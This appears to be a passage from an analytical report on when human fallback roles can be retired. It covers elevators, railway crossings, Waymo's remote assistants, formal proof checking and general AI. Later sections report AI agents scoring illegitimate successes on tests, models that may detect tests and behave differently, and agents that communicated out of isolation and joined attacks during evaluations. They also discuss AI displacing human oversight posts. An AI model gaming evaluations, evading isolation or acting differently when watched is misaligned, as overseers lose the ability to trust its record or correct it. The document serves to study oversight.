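| Condition | Office elevators | Telephone switching | GoA4 metros | Electronic exchanges | Canadian lighthouses | Deep-station elevators | Subway conductors | Hixon crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bounded task, closed setting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
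| 2. Safe state | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| 3. Visible, local failures | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| 4. Sound evidence | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| 5. Standby adds little | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| 6. Residual duties covered | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
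| 7. Capable people elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 8. Savings and acceptance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Savings only | Savings only | Savings only | Yes |
| What happened | Retired | Retired | Relocated | Mostly retired | Many withdrawn, some kept | Kept until at least 2023 | Kept on many trains | Withdrawn too soon |

### Why unjustified withdrawals happen

Only the row for savings and acceptance matches which posts ended and which were kept. The elevators in New York's deep stations meet the technical conditions at least as well as the metros that run without staff. The elevators kept their operators because a union, local politicians and riders objected to removing them. Such delays cost money but may sometimes be worth it, for example if riders are safer with someone in uniform nearby.

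Hixon shows the opposite danger, that a role can be removed without a check on what it was preventing. Replacing the crossing keepers saved the railway between £900 and £3,500 a year at each crossing. The ministry calculated that automatic barriers would cut the time road vehicles lost by at least 90 percent at four crossings it had surveyed. Parliament had permitted the change in 1957, motoring organizations welcomed it, and many local authorities asked for it.

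The officials at Hixon were generally careful about safety. They visited France, the Netherlands and Belgium, began with quiet roads, and had only two crossings in use by the end of 1961. They thought hard about impatient motorists who might weave around the barriers, and kept the warning short partly to discourage them, but the short warning put slow vehicles in danger. Nobody had asked how long the longest and slowest vehicle would need to cross. The inquiry thought that asking this would probably have revealed the problem from the beginning.

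Savings and public acceptance are poor evidence that a person is no longer needed, because neither depends much on rare accidents. An owner sees the savings every year, but the risk of a disaster that happens once in several decades may not affect the accounts or public opinion until one occurs.

### Which conditions look necessary?

A closed setting, a safe state and visible local failures each limit how often a machine does harm or how much harm it does. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a lighthouse has no safe state, but sailors can see when a light is out, and Canadian law requires them to report it. No single condition looks necessary, though Hixon met none of the three.

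The duties left over after automation don't always have to be reassigned. An owner can justifiably drop a duty that is worth little, as long as someone has found out what it was. The condition that a standby person must add little mostly restates the question, since how much the person adds largely decides whether the role is worth keeping.

A fallback role seems hardest to end safely without sound evidence and capable people elsewhere. Hixon, the only case in the table where evidence about the relevant danger was missing, had the deadliest crash. People who could repair the system were available in every case that went well, including those where nobody could take over the machine's task.

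These conclusions are weak because they rest on only eight cases. Suppose half of all automated jobs have some feature unrelated to whether people stay. The chance that four retired roles would all share it is one in sixteen. If a researcher checks eight such features, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one appears in all four roles is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40 percent.

The table also has only eight cases, while eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways. The cases are well known and were chosen partly because they seemed instructive, and the conditions come from the same cases that appear to support them. A fairer test would take roles that weren't used to write the list, have people who don't know the outcomes score them, and then compare the scores with what happened.

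Even Hixon partly met the condition about people elsewhere, since it had a signalman on the telephone and engineers who could alter the barriers afterward. Every machine in the table had people who could repair and redesign it, so the cases can't show what would happen if those people went too.

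## How much do driverless taxis still depend on people?

Driverless taxis meet few of the conditions that made elevators easy to leave unattended. Software trained on driving data steers them through open streets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 of these cars in October 2026, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The company keeps staff on duty around the clock to answer requests from cars that cannot continue or whose software is uncertain how to proceed.

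### How the safety driver left the car

California has let companies test self-driving cars with a safety driver since the early 2010s, and without one since April 2018. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in June 2026, and six had received permits to test without one.

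California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the steps stricter in April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Ordinary cars must complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

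By the rule of three, those 50,000 miles without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, a limit about thirty times the US rate for reported crashes. Most of the evidence for safety therefore has to come from the safety case.

Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, lost its permit after removing the driver. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, which was the safe state, but its software could not detect that it had to stay there, so it moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding it.

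### Answering a question or driving the car

The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program their cars to stop and request help from staff when the software can't determine with confidence what to do. If the connection to the staff fails, the car typically pulls over and waits, provided it can reach the side of the road without help.

California's rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time.

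Delay hardly matters when a stopped car is waiting for a remote worker's answer, but it would matter much more if that worker were driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's American centers and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver would be reacting to an outdated image.

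Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving on the road. Some of its American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

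All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

Waymo's assistants respond when a car sends a request rather than watching the cars continuously, so they can't help if the software makes a mistake without detecting a problem. The safety driver in Tempe was at least supposed to notice such mistakes.

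### How many people, and how often?

On February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Each week, the cars were driving more than four million miles and providing more than 400,000 rides. These are Waymo's latest staffing figures, but its fleet has since grown by half. In September, Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides in California alone, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

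Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, it would need about 470 assistants on duty. The company expects staffing needs to change as the cars learn to handle more situations alone.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. Senator Markey's office asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four others, and all seven refused to say. Outsiders can't work it out from the ratio of 43 cars to one assistant either. If each request took one minute, 70 assistants working without a pause could answer about 700,000 a week, or one for every six miles driven. But the true rate could be one every thousand miles with the same number of assistants.

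Waymo is hard to compare with its competitors because there is little data. Tesla gave no figure for delay, and Zoox reported a worst case of a third of a second. Motional's cars typically still have a supervisor on board.

### What the crash figures can show

Companies reported 927 crashes to the federal road safety agency in the year before June 2026. Since 2021, they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) refers to the company's "record of improving road safety", but these totals can't be used to confirm or refute that.

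A fair comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers would need the miles driven for each crash count, and figures for human drivers on the same kinds of streets. It would also have to define a crash the same way for both, because people often don't report minor scrapes. The type of crash matters too. Of the self-driving crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022, 58 percent were rear-end collisions. The driver behind may have been following too closely, or the self-driving car may have braked for no good reason.

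Waymo's record is still short for judging its death rate. RAND estimated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the national one. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by December 2025. At four million miles a week, it would have reached about 300 million a year later, only slightly more than RAND's minimum.

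At that pace, it would take more than fifty years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to show a rate 20 percent lower. With 20,000 cars, each driving as much as Waymo's cars did in February, it would take about eight years. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes rural roads and freeways. In addition, Waymo keeps changing its software.

### When San Francisco lost power

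On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. In a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- From noon, the cars met dark signals without notable trouble.
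- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed down.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these were due to ordinary congestion. After more than 96 percent of all the stops, the cars resumed driving on their own. Staff had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases.

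Long waits can develop even when requests arrive only slightly faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each answer one request a minute, and the cars send twelve requests a minute. The backlog grows by two a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the newest will wait six minutes. Waymo can normally share one assistant among dozens of cars because the cars seldom need help at the same moment, but the power cut gave many of them the same problem at once.

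The cars also got in one another's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet research center at Stanford Law School, clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if assistants treat each car separately.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. First responders moved two cars themselves. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo said at a January hearing that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It released the number of stops three weeks later.

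Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, wanted the government to require backup remote staff for such events, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

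Both criticisms are reasonable, but more staff would have solved only part of the problem. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Some cars were probably waiting for permission they didn't need to proceed safely.

Waymo's main changes reduce the need for people. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for human help. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. These measures should help in another power cut, though an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause a different kind of jam. According to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), traffic jams on July 4, 2026, brought the cars further public scrutiny.

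### What California requires of remote staff

California's new rules require both remote assistants and remote drivers to have a valid driver's license and suitable training, and to be able to immobilize the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. The license can be foreign, so the roughly half of Waymo's assistants who work abroad don't need an American one. Senator Markey's report describes this as a safety risk, but doesn't show that these assistants make more mistakes.

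Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes.

The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. But it applies to calls from officials, not to the requests from cars that caused the backlog. Neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly's overview mentions a minimum number of assistants per vehicle.

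Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. More than 96 percent of the long stops in December 2025 would not count under that definition. The Public Utilities Commission's separate measure, which Waymo used in its filing, includes them.

The federal government had no standards for remote assistance when Senator Markey's office wrote its report. In July 2026, a Bay Area member of Congress introduced a bill on how driverless cars should behave around emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

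### Closed lanes and police signals

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognize closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. Cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

The problem returned when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways starting November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways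 After A Series Of Incidents*).

Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

These failures show a more worrying weakness in the human fallback than the December power cut did. During the power cut, the cars stopped and requested help, but a car that doesn't recognize a closed lane may not request any. Hiring more assistants wouldn't fix that unless they also watched the cars.

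### Retired or relocated?

The table applies the eight conditions to Waymo. As before, the ratings are rough judgments.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bounded task, closed setting | No | Waymo chooses where its cars go but can't control what they meet there. |
| 2. Safe state | Partly | A stopped car is usually safe, but it can block a fire engine or a freeway lane. |
| 3. Visible, local failures | Partly | A stalled car is obvious, but software may miss a closed lane, and one power cut affected many cars. |
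| 4. Sound evidence | Partly | The cars have driven enough to study ordinary crashes, but not deaths. |
| 5. Standby adds little | Partly | Remote staff are too far away to prevent most collisions, but they get stuck cars moving. |
| 6. Residual duties covered | Partly | Staff can talk to passengers and emergency crews, but cars have disobeyed police signals. |
| 7. Capable people elsewhere | Yes | Engineers can change the software and regulators can restrict the fleet, though the June recall didn't end the freeway problem. |
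| 8. Savings and acceptance | Partly | Many people ride, but 81 percent of Americans in a 2026 poll were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. The savings are unclear. |

Waymo has moved its human fallback out of the car. Nobody sits ready to take the wheel, but assistants elsewhere are available to help the car decide what to do. Other staff drive to cars that are stuck and move them manually, much as metro staff walk to a stalled train. Tesla has also moved some of the driving itself to people outside the car.

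Waymo's changes after the power cut are a step toward fully retiring the human fallback role, because the cars now need permission from people less often. The best measure of further progress would be the number of requests per mile, which the companies have refused to disclose.

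## Can a general AI system's reliability be shown well enough?

A driverless taxi does one kind of work, so its maker can measure reliability in crashes per mile. A general AI system might both prove theorems and reorganize a company's accounts, and no single measure covers both. How well anyone can show its reliability therefore depends on the work. A separate program can check every step of some results, but for most other work people have to infer reliability from past performance.

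The first five of the eight conditions concern the machine, the evidence about it, and what a person standing by would add. The table gives rough judgments for both kinds of work.

| Condition | Results with an independent checker | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bounded task, closed setting | Yes. Someone fixes the statement in advance. | No. Users can ask for almost anything. |
| 2. Safe state | Yes. A rejected proof does no harm. | Partly. The system can stop but can't always undo what it has done. |
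| 3. Visible, local failures | Mostly. The checker rejects a bad proof but can't recognize a wrong statement. | No. A wrong answer may look right, and copies share faults. |
| 4. Sound evidence | Yes, for the exact statement. | Partly for common failures, no for rare disasters. |
| 5. Standby adds little | Yes for the proof, no for the statement. | Unclear. |

### When a computer can check the result

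The case for doing without people is strongest when an AI's answer comes with a formal proof. The AI writes its argument in a programming language such as Lean, and a separate program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that has itself been proved correct. It is simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly, like the door interlock on an early push-button elevator.

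Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how far this can go. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading 1,000 lines every working day would need about fifty years to finish it. People don't need to read the proof because the computer checks every line, and the theorem itself is short enough for any mathematician to read.

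The same method works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Developers usually look for crashes in such libraries with fuzz tests, programs that feed them huge numbers of odd inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They guarantee that each program will finish on any of these inputs without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. Testing could never cover every input, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

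An owner who relies on such a proof doesn't need to show that the AI is reliable. A proof that passes the check is just as good even if the AI fails nine times in ten, changes every month or shares its faults with a million copies.

### Did the computer check the right statement?

A proof checker guarantees that a statement follows from certain definitions and assumptions, but people still have to judge whether it is the statement they wanted. This is easy for Fermat's theorem and harder for software. For example, an image decoder that always produced a blank picture could still be proved never to crash. The library proofs also describe a model of one kind of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, so they don't automatically apply to other computers or other ways of using the libraries.

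Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a valid proof can mislead because the formal description may not match the real program. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database keeps its copies in agreement, it gave more or less the textbook version of the method. The description passed every check but had little to do with the actual code.

Second, the statement may not express what its author meant. In one experiment, an AI had to translate a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI declared *x* to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

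Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which the computer accepted 89.5 percent of an AI's translations of graduate-level mathematics as well formed, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. If both figures refer to all the translations, almost a third of the accepted ones meant something else. Checking with a second AI helps but doesn't solve the problem, since AI judges in another study missed a quarter of the faults in formal descriptions of what programs should do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficult part, but the figures come from other researchers.

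People can therefore stop checking each result, but they still need to check each statement. This still saves a lot of work because one carefully reviewed statement about a library covers every input and remains useful when the code changes.

### Work that no program can fully check

Nobody can state as a theorem that a business plan is sensible or that a research project is worth doing. Failures in this kind of work may also go unnoticed. A mistaken legal memo, for example, can read just like a correct one.

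Automatic scoring can count illegitimate runs as successes, even on tasks designed for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed runs that its software had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. It judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An AI system can pass an ordinary test illegitimately in ways that a proof checker wouldn't allow.

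AI systems also do worse where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked several systems to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

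A system's track record also goes out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The new model could handle software tasks more than twice as long as Opus 4.5 could. A record collected with Opus 4.5 therefore described a system that many users had already replaced.

The best reply in favor of withdrawing human reviewers is that people who review a very accurate AI may spoil more answers than they correct, especially if its wrong answers look right to them. Condition 5 would then hold and removing the reviewers would do no harm, but this doesn't show that the system is safe enough to use.

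### From 27 hours to 23 minutes

METR sums up an AI's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. This figure describes how difficult the tasks are, and an AI usually finishes them much faster than a person.

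A machine that runs unattended needs to succeed far more than half the time. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. An AI that completes half of its 27-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its 54-hour tasks, because it has to get through two 27-hour stretches in a row. The longest task it can complete with probability *p* is

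*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

where *T*₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon. For *p* = 0.99 the fraction is 0.0145, so 27 hours shrink to about 23 minutes. At 80 percent success the horizon would be 8.7 hours, and at 99.9 percent just over two minutes. Twenty tasks of 23 minutes fill a working day, so an AI that did them at a person's pace would fail about once a week.

Measured data suggest that the 99 percent horizon is shorter than 23 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15. The gap was wider for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives it a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, where a constant rate predicts 44. If the newest models had a success curve of the same shape as GPT-5's, a 50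 percent horizon of 27 hours would mean a 99 percent horizon of about six minutes.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his conclusion from 2026 that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. An AI that had survived the start of a long task would then be less likely to fail during the rest of it, but short tasks would be riskier than a constant rate implies. Zhao also cites curves that Hamilton fitted to leading models in 2026. Applied to 27 hours, they give a 99 percent horizon of 1.5 to 15 minutes.

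All these figures extend a curve well beyond the success rates it was meant to describe. METR fits a two-parameter curve to each model's results, so even its 80 percent horizons partly reflect how the model did on much harder tasks. Measuring a 99 percent horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is also the number the rule of three requires. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2 percent were impossible to solve, every model would score at most 98 percent and its 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

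This is feasible but takes a lot of work. Having a skilled person complete 300 tasks of 27 hours each would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Showing 99.99 percent reliability the same way would take 30,000 tasks and about 400 years of work.

The human times add uncertainty too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For short tasks, the time a human needs may have little to do with how difficult the task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks. If that holds for newer models, giving an AI shorter tasks within this range would make it only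 slightly more reliable.

Real work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80 percent horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured inside their own companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the gap is much larger than the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

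### Do AI agents fail at random?

An AI with a 50 percent success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the other half. GPT-5 falls between these extremes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

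METR normally runs each task six times, so "always" here usually means six successes out of six. With 95 percent confidence, that result rules out only a failure rate above 39 percent on that task.

Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, and the runs are independent, four attempts at a ten-minute task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a forty-minute task of the same kind. The horizon for succeeding four times in a row should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In another analysis of METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

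AI agents thus succeed and fail more consistently than a constant failure rate predicts. Zhao suggests that the failure rate may rise during a task, or that the time a task takes a human may be only a rough guide to how difficult an AI finds it. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because each task has only one length. The data can't support Ord's newer view either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same falling curve.

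Researchers can learn more by following an agent through a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (September 2026) does this for up to 20 steps and estimates the risk at each step separately, so it doesn't have to assume that the risk stays the same.

Consistency is useful if an owner can find out which tasks the AI always gets right, because the owner could then leave those to the AI and keep people for the rest. But backup copies are much less useful when the AI fails consistently. If a hundred copies of GPT-5 voted on every answer, they would still fail the third of the tasks that GPT-5 never solved.

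### A system that may recognize a test

A failure-free record supports a claim about future use only if the machine will behave the same way then as it did when the record was made. An elevator runs the same way whether it carries an inspector or a passenger, but an AI system can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because tests often contain artificial details, and it may then act differently.

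Suppose assessors think there is a 10 percent chance that a system behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every test, it will pass them all, just as a system that always behaves well would. Because the results are equally likely in both cases, the assessors' estimate should still be 10 percent after a million passed tests. Only different evidence can lower it, such as tests the system can't recognize, records from real use, or an examination of how the system reaches its decisions.

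Two investigations in 2026 show why assessors take such possibilities seriously. In August, METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated during an evaluation when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined an attack on another company. In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test. It also reported that newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

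The newer models' lower attack rate could mean that they have better values or that they are better at noticing tests. But both incidents happened during tests, so testing still exposes some dangerous behavior. The first incident also weakens any calculation that treats each copy of an AI as an independent trial, because copies that communicate can fail together.

### What if one failure could cost $10 trillion?

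The formula for a standby post shows how much evidence an owner would need when a failure could be catastrophic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general AI system could cause a loss of $10 trillion, that people on standby would have a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, and that they cost $1 billion a year. Leaving out their other duties and any harm they do, the post pays for itself as long as

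*q* × 0.1 × $10 trillion > $1 billion

where *q* is the number of such failures a year. The people are worth their cost unless *q* is below 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 years. By the rule of three, showing this from the record alone takes about 3,000 independent years without a failure. If a new version appeared every two and a half months, that record would span more than 14,000 versions.

Running more copies of the system doesn't shorten the wait for enough evidence. A thousand copies collect 3,000 years of operation in three years, which could show that each copy fails less than once in 1,000 years. But at a rate of one failure per 1,000 years, a thousand copies would still cause one disaster a year. The owner needs to know how often the copies fail as a group, and each year of operation adds only one year of evidence about that.

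The result depends heavily on how likely people are to prevent the loss. If their chance were only one in a thousand, they would be worth their cost only if failures came more than once in ten years, and thirty years without a failure would be enough to justify removing them. The same would be true if human checks slowed useful work so much that their true cost was $100 billion a year. Harmful interventions would also weaken the case for keeping people in the role, since wrongly shutting down a system that hospitals and power grids rely on could itself cause a disaster.

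An owner might also have other reasons to think *q* is tiny, such as a convincing analysis of how the system works. Removing the people could then be reasonable without 3,000 years of evidence. But the decision would depend almost entirely on that analysis, because no practical record would be long enough to confirm it.

### Smaller deployments and proven parts

One way around the problem is to limit the damage each deployment can do. Suppose a deployment could lose at most $100 million, and a person standing by costs $100,000 a year and again has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the loss. The person is worth keeping only if the deployment fails more than once in a hundred years. Running three hundred separate deployments for one year could show that they fail less often than that.

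This works only if the deployments are separate. If 100,000 of them share a fault and each loses $100 million, the total is $10 trillion again. The agents that METR investigated in August were also supposed to be isolated. Limits also make a system less useful, because one that can't affect anything important can't do much of the work people would want general AI to do.

The other approach is to prove only the most important parts correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, expects people to build technology around components they can verify. A bank could put a small, proven program between an AI and its payment system to block any transfer above $10,000. An engineering firm could have an AI design a pump controller, prove that the controller never exceeds a safe pressure, and run it without the AI. In both cases, a narrow system that people can examine handles the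 part that has to be safe, while the general AI does the creative work.

Keles also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and is not reassured just because someone has verified a system. Verification protects only against dangers that someone has stated precisely, and "no harmful advice" is much harder to state precisely than "no transfer above $10,000." Even the transfer rule would let an AI send a thousand transfers of $9,999 unless the rule's author also limited the total.

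## Who could stop or correct general AI if people withdrew?

Someone at the bank still has to notice the gap in the transfer rule and close it. In the earlier cases, people did this kind of work even after the operators had gone. Engineers traced the software error that blocked AT&T's calls in 1990, other engineers redesigned the circuit that sent a Yokohama train backward, and the SEC fined Knight Capital. General AI could eventually do these jobs too, which might leave no people to find and correct its failures.

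### An argument about higher posts

Stopping, repairing, redesigning and regulating a machine are higher posts than running it, because whoever holds them can overrule or change the machine. They give a reason to treat general AI differently from an elevator:

1. Where people withdrew from a machine safely, other people in higher posts could still correct it.
2. General AI could do the work of the higher posts too.
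3. Cost and competition will push people out of these posts, possibly before anyone has good evidence that AI is fit to hold them.
4. Once people have left every post, they may be unable to correct a fault that the AI systems share, or to return.
5. Therefore the earlier cases don't justify withdrawing from general AI completely, even if they justify withdrawing from particular posts.

The history behind this argument is one-sided. All eight machines compared earlier had people in higher posts, so complete withdrawal would have no precedent.

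General AI can, by definition, supervise, repair and design other systems. It can also do some of the work of regulation, such as inspecting a metro or drafting a safety rule, but the rule binds the operator only because a legislature gave someone the authority to make it. People could keep that authority after they stopped doing the work, though they would then depend on AI to explain what they were deciding.

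Whether people will leave these posts, and whether they could return, is much more controversial.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. In this account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

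If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. It would lose little if its citizens stopped working, and would have less reason to educate or listen to them. Companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion in favor of more automation. People might still live well while controlling a shrinking share of the world's resources. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

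Workers can also refuse orders, a residual duty that job descriptions don't mention. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave, notes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI could remove that check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. If the training succeeds, Claude will also take over the duty to refuse.

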